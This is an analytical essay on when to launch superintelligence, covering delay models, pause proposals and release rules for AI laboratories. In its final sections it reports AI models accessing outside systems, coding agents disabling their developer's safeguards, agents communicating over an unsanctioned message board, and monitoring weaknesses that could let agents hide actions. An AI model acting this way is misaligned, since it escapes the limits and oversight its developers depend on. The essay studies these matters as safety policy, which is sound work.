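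### What undiscovered flaws do to the best delay

A simpler model makes it easier to see the effect of undiscovered flaws. Bostrom credits it to Binder (2021), who weighed the yearly background risk of waiting against the one-off risk of launching. Let *m* be the background risk and *a*(*t*) the chance that a launch after *t* years succeeds. The chance of surviving until the launch and then succeeding is

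exp(−*mt*) × *a*(*t*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at a proportional rate of *m* and raises the second at a proportional rate of *a*′(*t*)/*a*(*t*). It is worth waiting as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best time to launch is when

*a*′(*t*)/*a*(*t*) = *m*.

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that the background risk is 1% a year, and that known flaws give an immediate launch a 20% chance of disaster. Work on those flaws reduces this risk at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, or about 39% each year. Then *a*(*t*) is 1 − 0.2 exp(−0.5*t*), and the rule becomes

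0.1 exp(−0.5*t*) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.2 exp(−0.5*t*)).

This gives exp(−0.5*t*) = 0.01/0.102, or about 0.098, so the best delay is 4.6 years. The chance of a good outcome is then about 94%.

Adding a 10% chance of disaster from flaws that no amount of work will reveal changes the chance of success to 0.9 − 0.2 exp(−0.5*t*). The same steps then give exp(−0.5*t*) = 0.009/0.102, or about 0.088, so the best delay is 4.9 years. These flaws lower the chance of a good outcome from 94% to 84%, but they lengthen the best delay by less than three months. Even that increase comes from adding the two risks together. If these flaws were independent of the known ones, they would multiply the chance of success by 0.9 at every date, and the best delay would stay at 4.6 years.

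Suppose instead that research gradually finds and repairs the undiscovered flaws, so that their 10% falls at a rate of 0.1 a year. The rule is now

0.102 exp(−0.5*t*) + 0.011 exp(−0.1*t*) = 0.01.

Solving the equation numerically gives a best delay of 6.4 years, at which the two terms on the left are about 0.0042 and 0.0058. The chance of a good outcome is then about 88%. If research removed these flaws as fast as the known ones, the best delay would be only 5.5 years. As in Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when people solve problems slowly but do solve them.

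The effect is much larger when the background risk is low, as the table shows for the same illustration.

| Yearly background risk | Best delay with known flaws only | With undiscovered flaws that nobody can find | With undiscovered flaws that research slowly finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 1% | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 0.1% | 9.2 years | 9.4 years | 23.1 years |

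Binder's rule doesn't compare waiting with adding a different safeguard, even though adding one is the better response to flaws that waiting can't reveal. The rule also never rules out launching, because it assumes a constant background risk that would eventually destroy humanity anyway. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but may be false, since people might reduce the other dangers over time.

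The starting risk in Bostrom's model covers every way a launch could kill everyone, so it should include undiscovered flaws, but a developer's safety case may cover only known ones. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the developer enters a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is eight months. If undiscovered flaws make the true starting risk 30%, and research reduces the added risk just as quickly, the best delay is about four and a half years.

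### Whose lives count

The first row of the last table uses the average person's yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's model. That is the right background risk for someone who cares only about people now alive. Someone whose main concern is the survival of humanity should use the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, which is probably far lower. Everyone now alive could die of old age without humanity dying out. If research slowly finds the undiscovered flaws, the best delay in the illustration is 3.7 years in the first row and 23.1 years in the last.

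Bostrom's own model shows how much this choice matters. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people now alive is 9.4 years away, when the risk is about 19%. Launching then would give them a life expectancy of about 910 years, by the formula above. Waiting ten more years would reduce that to about 822 years, but it would also reduce the risk to 6.5%. Someone who gave even modest weight to all future generations would surely accept the longer wait.

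In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for leaving out humanity's long-term future. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and was shocked by the omission because Bostrom is known for arguing that this future matters. Bostrom states the restriction openly and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this is a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that readers will take as advice. A note at the top of the paper's online copy says that the analysis including future generations might never get done.

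Working out what follows from one moral view is reasonable, as long as readers remember which view it is. The comparison with surgery makes that harder to remember, because a failed operation kills only one patient. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could equally be the expected share of people who die. On that measure, a 20% chance of killing everyone is as bad as the certainty of killing a fifth of humanity, even though the second outcome, while monstrous, would leave survivors who would have descendants.

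Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people now alive want. He expects that the average person, offered a chance to live to 1,000 in return for some risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would refuse at a 95% risk and even at 1%. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom himself agrees that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

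Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion doesn't resolve this disagreement. He uses a moderate figure from health economics, which makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss. But they would still value 1,400 years of life about 14 times as much as 40, so they would accept up to about a 93% risk of immediate death for the longer life. The figure presumably comes from questions about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it applies to such long ones.

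A patient also has to consent to an operation. Häggström thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before creating superintelligence, but that requiring everyone's consent would be too much. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A vote would not determine how dangerous the launch is, but it would let people apply their own values instead of an economist's estimate of them.

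Even people who think only of their own survival would disagree about the launch date. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that a policy giving priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. Such a policy would favour a later launch if life had little further value after about seventy. He rejects that premise because much of what makes old age bad, such as illness and loneliness, might disappear after a successful launch. He also cites a finding that more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

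Caring about future generations doesn't always favour delay, however. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up all technology equally tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. There are exceptions, such as when policy fails badly enough. Most proposals to delay superintelligence would slow AI while safety research continued, so the argument is weaker against them than against slowing technology in general.

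### Proposals for a long delay

Axios' *First look* describes a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal's six authors include Kokotajlo, who also wrote about the point of no return in AI development. They want the world's major powers to agree to a slowdown that the United States and China can verify. Companies in several countries would then develop AI gradually and publish everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders could check their work.

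Bostrom would develop the capability quickly and pause at the end, when he expects research to be most productive. The AI Futures Project would instead spread development over many years rather than one, "maybe a decade or so" in the words of the proposal's co-author Thomas Larsen. This is partly because, besides losing control of AI, the proposal's authors fear mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and because governments need time to make policy. A few months with a finished system in a laboratory would do little about these other problems, and Bostrom's models don't include them.

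Yudkowsky and Soares go further and propose an international ban. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They think an early launch would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, a long delay makes sense even in Bostrom's model, as long as research makes some progress. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay in his basic model is 58 years.

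Bostrom's main reply to such proposals is that real pauses can go wrong. A ban might drive research to less careful developers or countries, or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security might push research into the military. Governments might need strong powers to enforce a ban and then keep them. If research on chips and algorithms continued during a ban on building new systems, AI might advance explosively once the ban ended, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered.

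These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, with more risk of bureaucracy or military control. A worldwide ban with effective inspections would leave fewer places for research to continue in secret, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He does see a possible role for a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspended large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

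The list is plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the harms apply less to the AI Futures Project's proposal than to a complete stop. If companies kept developing AI slowly and in the open, people would still learn to live with weaker systems, and there would be less unused progress to release all at once. Verification would still be difficult. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know that governments may not listen, but think they should still recommend what would be best.

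Binder's rule gives a rough test of whether a long delay is worthwhile. At a background risk of 1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by about 10%. If an immediate launch would have an 80% chance of success, the delay has to raise that chance to at least 88% to be worthwhile. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the required chance is only about 81%.

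## Which rules for proceeding allow for flaws nobody has found?

The models of delay need numbers that nobody has, such as how fast safety research reduces the danger. A laboratory is more likely to use a simple rule, and the obvious one is to go ahead once every known flaw is resolved. Staff can check whether they have met this rule, and anyone who finds a problem can hold up the release. But a laboratory can meet the rule without having looked thoroughly for flaws.

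The rule also makes the release date depend on how quickly people deal with known flaws, so safety research that speeds up this work has the awkward side effect of bringing the release forward.

### Can solving visible problems do harm?

Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving the problems leaders can see leaves less time to solve the rest. This can happen when leaders release a system as soon as the problems they can see are solved. Suppose a system has one visible problem and one hidden problem, and either would cause a disaster if it remained at release. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the hidden problem and gets it fixed. If the visible problem takes ten years to solve, there is a 35% chance that the hidden one remains at release. If extra researchers halve that time, the chance rises to 59%.

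But perhaps the leaders would have released the system after five years anyway. In that case, the extra researchers lower the chance of disaster from 100% to 59%. With these numbers, their work does harm only if the chance that the leaders would have waited is above 63%.

Several commenters on Dai's post doubt that leaders would wait. One expects competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. Another thinks Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. On this view, improving the specification makes the model safer without bringing its release forward.

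Dai replies that the argument then applies only to problems that would delay a release, such as a model that says it wants humans to go extinct or helps terrorists on request. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument much narrower, because much safety research is on problems that have never delayed a release.

Solving visible problems may also help researchers solve less visible ones. Dai attributes a similar argument to Paul Christiano, who sees learning to align today's models as preparation for aligning much more capable ones. In the example, the extra researchers do no harm if what they learn raises the yearly chance of finding the hidden problem from 10% to at least 19%. Dai would ask Christiano whether there are problems even less visible than the ones this work leads to. There may well be, and experience with real systems is one way to find them. Another commenter points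 out that a problem is usually easier to work on once researchers can demonstrate it in an experiment, which also makes it visible.

One commenter agrees with Dai's conclusion for a different reason, which is that some methods that solve visible problems make hidden ones worse. The commenter's main example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The worry is presumably that the model learns to please its raters, which would remove obviously bad answers but could encourage the slow bad advice in the laboratory example.

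The same commenter distrusts any argument that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answers that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it. The argument could still put people off useful work. Another commenter says that fear of accidentally advancing AI already stops some researchers from thinking about concrete ideas.

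Dai recommends continuing safety research but using it to make hidden problems visible, which Dai considers almost as good as solving them. Like the rest of the argument, this depends on the doubtful assumption that leaders will heed visible problems. If they ignore them, solving visible problems does no harm, and making more problems visible does little good.

One of Dai's points holds despite all these objections. Decision-makers may not realise that they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see, and Dai suggests that this could be the most important hidden problem of all. A reply, probably by Dai, favours stopping AI development and then patiently searching for considerations "until it looks like we've finally found all of the most important ones". That would be a far better search, but it would still end when nobody could think of anything else.

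### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make the stronger argument that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip but won't get her to the top. With it, she will fall from higher up and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it is better not to give it to her.

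The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, because these don't obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous. They also present the argument as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion.

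The argument depends most on its first premise, for which Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. It takes great precision to prevent all harm and none to cause it. And if AI's power to protect people grows only as fast as its power to hurt them, the balance will fluctuate, and a single bad period could be enough for a disaster.

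If the chance of a failure stays the same every year, a failure is bound to happen eventually. At 10% a year, there is a 96% chance of one within 30 years. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. The premise therefore requires a minimum yearly risk. Human fallibility may well set one, but its size matters a great deal. With a minimum of 0.1% a year, failure is certain in the long run, but the chance of one in the next century is only about 10%. Few people would give up a century of protection because the measure will fail at some point in the next few thousand years.

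In reply to another objection, Cappelen and colleagues themselves deny that anyone can be completely sure of an AI catastrophe, because a superintelligence might ignore us, as we mostly ignore ants. They mean the end of humanity, not 10,000 deaths, but the same possibility makes both less certain.

However, the argument can still hold when failure isn't certain. Suppose a fall from four feet does a harm of 1 and a fatal fall does a harm of 1,000. If the climber will definitely fall from four feet without chalk, and reaching the top is worth nothing, the chalk is worth giving only if her chance of a fatal fall with it is below 0.1%.

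That calculation assumes that a small fall ends the climb. If she will get up and climb again, keeping the chalk from her may only mean that she breaks some bones before a later, fatal fall. AI developers have so far behaved like a climber who gets up again. Their failures in 2026 were far too small to count under the definition, but they led to pauses, not an end to development. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to every new climb. That works only if someone can keep refusing her the chalk and if she always falls from low down without it. Better chips and algorithms also make AI more powerful, and nobody can hold them back merely by refusing to make AI safer.

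They also mention handles fixed to the rock, which are harder to condemn because the climber could grab them to slow her fall as well as to climb. The laboratory's monitor resembles chalk, because each repair allows a wider release and none limits the harm from a flaw the monitor misses, while the power to recall the system resembles a handle. The argument is a good reason to prefer measures that, like the handles, can also limit harm, and to be suspicious of any rule that lets a developer go further each time the staff repair something.

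### Four other rules

A laboratory could replace or supplement the rule about known flaws with other rules. The table compares how each one might reveal an undiscovered flaw and what happens if nobody finds it.

| Condition for going ahead | How a flaw might come to light | If nobody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No known flaw is open | Someone happens to raise it | The release goes ahead |
| Outsiders have reviewed a positive case for safety | Reviewers look for gaps in the argument | The release goes ahead |
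| The estimated risk, including the risk of a mistaken argument, is below a limit | The rule requires no search | The release goes ahead only if the remaining doubt is small enough |
| Each step is reversible and has stopping conditions | The flaw causes a small failure that staff notice | The damage stays limited until the last step |
| Decision-makers have recorded what they don't understand | The record shows where to search | The release stops if the decision depends on something they don't understand |

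### A positive case that outsiders review

A rule that requires a safety case makes the laboratory argue that its system is safe, even if nobody has raised an objection. The laboratory must also argue that its list of dangers is complete. If outsiders review the argument, they may find gaps that the staff could not see, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

Two of those reviewers later took part in a trial that shows how badly a case can fit the decision it is used for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for use alongside people. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software, and the safety team considers relying on DeepMind's case. But that case covered use inside Google, and the earlier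 review had taken "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

The team could not answer the most serious objections, so it limited the agent to the product development team and added controls. The decision eventually changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on controls and evidence. This is a good result for an outside review, since it turned a bad decision into a safer one without approving or abandoning the plan.

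A flaw can still go undetected under this rule if the authors and the reviewers all miss it. Barrett and colleagues also warn that deadlines, and the use of AI to write documents, can produce a safety case that looks coherent but no human really understands. A director could then have a safety case and a favourable review from people who had mostly checked the document for internal consistency.

### A limit on the total risk

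Under a limit on acceptable risk, the chance of undiscovered flaws can block a release even when the search finds none. In the earlier example, the risk was 0.1% after the director allowed for a mistaken safety case. If the limit is 0.01%, the director can't release the system, even though every objection has an answer. To meet the limit, the staff would have to reduce the chance that the safety case is unsound from 2% to 0.2%, or find independent reasons to lower the starting risk from 5% to 0.5%.

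Nobody can measure either number directly, and a director who wants to release the system can always settle on 0.2%. Comparing the estimate with the laboratory's record gives some protection against this. If outside reviewers found serious gaps in three of its last ten safety cases, 0.2% is not a credible estimate of the chance of a serious gap in the next one. It also helps if people with no stake in the release choose the numbers before they know what the result will be.

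The limit doesn't specify where to look for flaws, so it works best with a rule that does. Without such a rule, the staff may spend their time arguing about the estimate.

### Reversible steps

Barrett and colleagues note that when uncertainty is high, people may be able to foresee only their next step. They should then be able to recover if it turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the laboratory gives its system to 0.1% of its users, then 1%, 10% and finally everyone. A flaw does damage in proportion to the number of users, up to 1,000 for a full release, and the staff have an even chance of noticing it by the end of each stage. The expected damage from the flaw is

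1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.125 × 1,000 = 156,

compared with 1,000 for an immediate full release. But 125 of the 156 comes from the last stage. If a flaw can show itself only in that stage, the expected damage is 1,000 again, and the small stages have merely postponed it. Such a flaw is also the closest match to the climber's late fall, because each successful stage gives the laboratory permission to go higher.

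The rule needs stopping conditions because people who want to continue will usually find a reason to. At OpenAI in June, the staff on call saw agents using an improvised message board and advised that the run could go on. A condition written beforehand, such as "stop if agents communicate in a way we did not set up", would have left less room for judgement, but somebody would have had to think of it. A broader condition, to stop whenever the system does something important that nobody can explain, would cover some flaws nobody has listed but cause more false alarms.

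### A record of what the decision-maker does not understand

Barrett and colleagues propose that the person responsible for a decision write a "Personal Understanding Statement". It covers the safety case, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, the decision-maker should be able to explain the reasoning, trace it to the evidence, predict what would change if an assumption failed, challenge the reasoning, and say how to revise it. A decision-maker who can't follow some part may rely on an expert, but has to say so and justify the trust.

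The statement also includes a register of gaps. For each item, the director records how well they understand it (fully, partly, only in its role or not at all) and whether the decision depends on understanding it. Not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision depends on the gap, the director must close it, rely on someone whose understanding can be justified, or not decide. Even vague unease goes into the statement, and the staff must then look for its cause.

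A register can't list an undiscovered flaw, but it can show where one might be. The laboratory's director might write, "I don't know how people's judgement changes after they have taken this system's advice for years." Anyone who followed up that entry would probably think of slow bad advice, even though the entry doesn't mention it. The rule about known flaws wouldn't apply to the entry, because the entry doesn't describe a flaw.

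There is little evidence that this method works. In a 12-week trial, a team of four, supported by two others, designed statements and tests for RobotCorp but never gave anyone the tests. The team found that writing the statements made them admit to gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the safety analysis. But they were also developing the method, so a sceptic would want to see a busy executive try it.

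Barrett and colleagues also applied the method to a much harder case, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty against work that brings superintelligence closer. They divided the argument into four claims: that current methods can lead to superintelligence, that the resulting systems will not be aligned with human survival, that a misaligned one would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final.

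This exposed choices that are easy to miss in the book. The argument leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing weaker systems, and it assumes that developers will keep using current training methods. The team suspected that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the argument. They also noticed that relying on experts is difficult because nobody has experience with a system that doesn't exist. They ran out of time before writing a personal statement for this case, so we don't know whether a head of government could produce a useful one.

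Their notes also appear to contain a mistake. Under "reversibility", they record that a country which refuses to sign could still sign later. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that is true only until somebody builds the system, and a careful team overlooked the most important fact about the decision. But because the team wrote the assumption down, a reader can find the error much more easily than if it had stayed in someone's head.

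### What developers did in 2026

The pauses of 2026 all followed failures that somebody had discovered. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests in July after it found records of a model reaching real systems. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

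During the September pause, OpenAI did more than repair that error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI fixed them. One was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, so they didn't hurry to release a new version, and the flawed one stayed in use for months.

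The discovery of a failure led OpenAI to search for others, which is a better response than the simplest rule requires. OpenAI then resumed training on 1 October. It seems to have applied the same rule after a stronger search, though it may also have weighed doubts it didn't publish.

Events in October gave some reason for such doubts. Within a week of the restart, coding agents had twice disabled OpenAI's own safeguards. The new defences were meant to prevent escapes to the internet, and neither case was one. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The reviewers had found these weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, so OpenAI may have known of them before it resumed training. OpenAI told the reviewers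 that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The commitment to outside evaluators comes closest to a precaution against flaws a developer hasn't found. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies had also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's stated reason is mainly accountability. It can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. But outsiders who see as much as the staff, without sharing their habits, may also find flaws the staff have missed.

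How much outside evaluators can find depends on the terms of their access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators at the lowest of three access levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, see less and need approval to publish.

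METR's team can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Protecting customers' privacy is reasonable, but slow bad advice would show up mainly in their conversations, so the team would be unlikely to notice it. CNA also reports concerns about independence, because the companies choose who reviews them. Under the arrangement CNA describes, METR has the right to look and to publish, but no power to stop a release.

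Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to have that power. The Decoder reports that he has called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for an agency that could block or withdraw models, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. These are sensible priorities, but they are another list, and a model could pass every test on it while giving its users harmful advice.

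### Would a strict rule forbid everything?

A rule requiring proof that no undiscovered flaws exist would forbid every release, because nobody can supply that proof. It would also forbid withdrawing a system that people depend on, since withdrawal can have undiscovered consequences. People tend to get around rules they can't satisfy. The Space Shuttle flew with thousands of waivers, and a laboratory with an impossible rule would probably grant exceptions too.

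None of the rules in the table requires such proof. A limit of one in 10,000 is demanding, but a laboratory can meet it with a low enough starting risk and a well-tested argument. The register allows the director to leave many gaps open. Barrett and colleagues point out that licensing authorities regularly approve high-risk systems that nobody has built yet. The authorities can do so because they can check the argument against similar systems, tested components and established theory.

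The objection has more force for a system unlike anything before it. With no predecessors and no established theory, people can judge only the quality of the reasoning, and a strict limit may be impossible to meet. But this blocks only the irreversible step. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people in this position make decisions designed to increase their understanding, such as deploying a system gradually. The laboratory can then keep working with versions it can recall until it has better evidence than reasoning alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any version we could learn enough from would be unsafe to study. For people who agree, the rule still forbids going further, and they would consider that the correct result.

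### Rivals who do not wait

A careful rule also does less good if only some developers follow it. Suppose five laboratories each plan an irreversible release. Four follow a rule that leaves each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth does not follow it and has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.5%.

The total risk falls only to 10.4% if the four careful laboratories cut their own risk to a tenth of its current level, but it falls to 4.9% if the fifth adopts the rule the others already follow. The figures would be different if the five systems shared the same flaws, but the total still could not be lower than the careless laboratory's own risk.

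This is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, makes a similar case. It says that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and asks for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in rules that also restrain their competitors, but that doesn't make the request wrong. However, a national law would not cover laboratories in other countries. Also, five laboratories that each meet a 1% limit create a total risk of almost 5%. To keep the total below 1%, a regulator would have to hold each of the five to about 0.2%, or allow fewer of them to take the step.

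The presence of rivals doesn't excuse every release. A developer that goes ahead because a careless rival might do so first adds its own risk immediately and may also persuade the rival to hurry. It has a stronger excuse if its release would prevent the rival's. In the example, a sixth laboratory with a 1% risk would raise the total risk unless its release made the careless fifth laboratory noticeably less likely to go ahead. With the other four unchanged, it would need to lower the fifth's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to about 9.1% to keep the total from rising.
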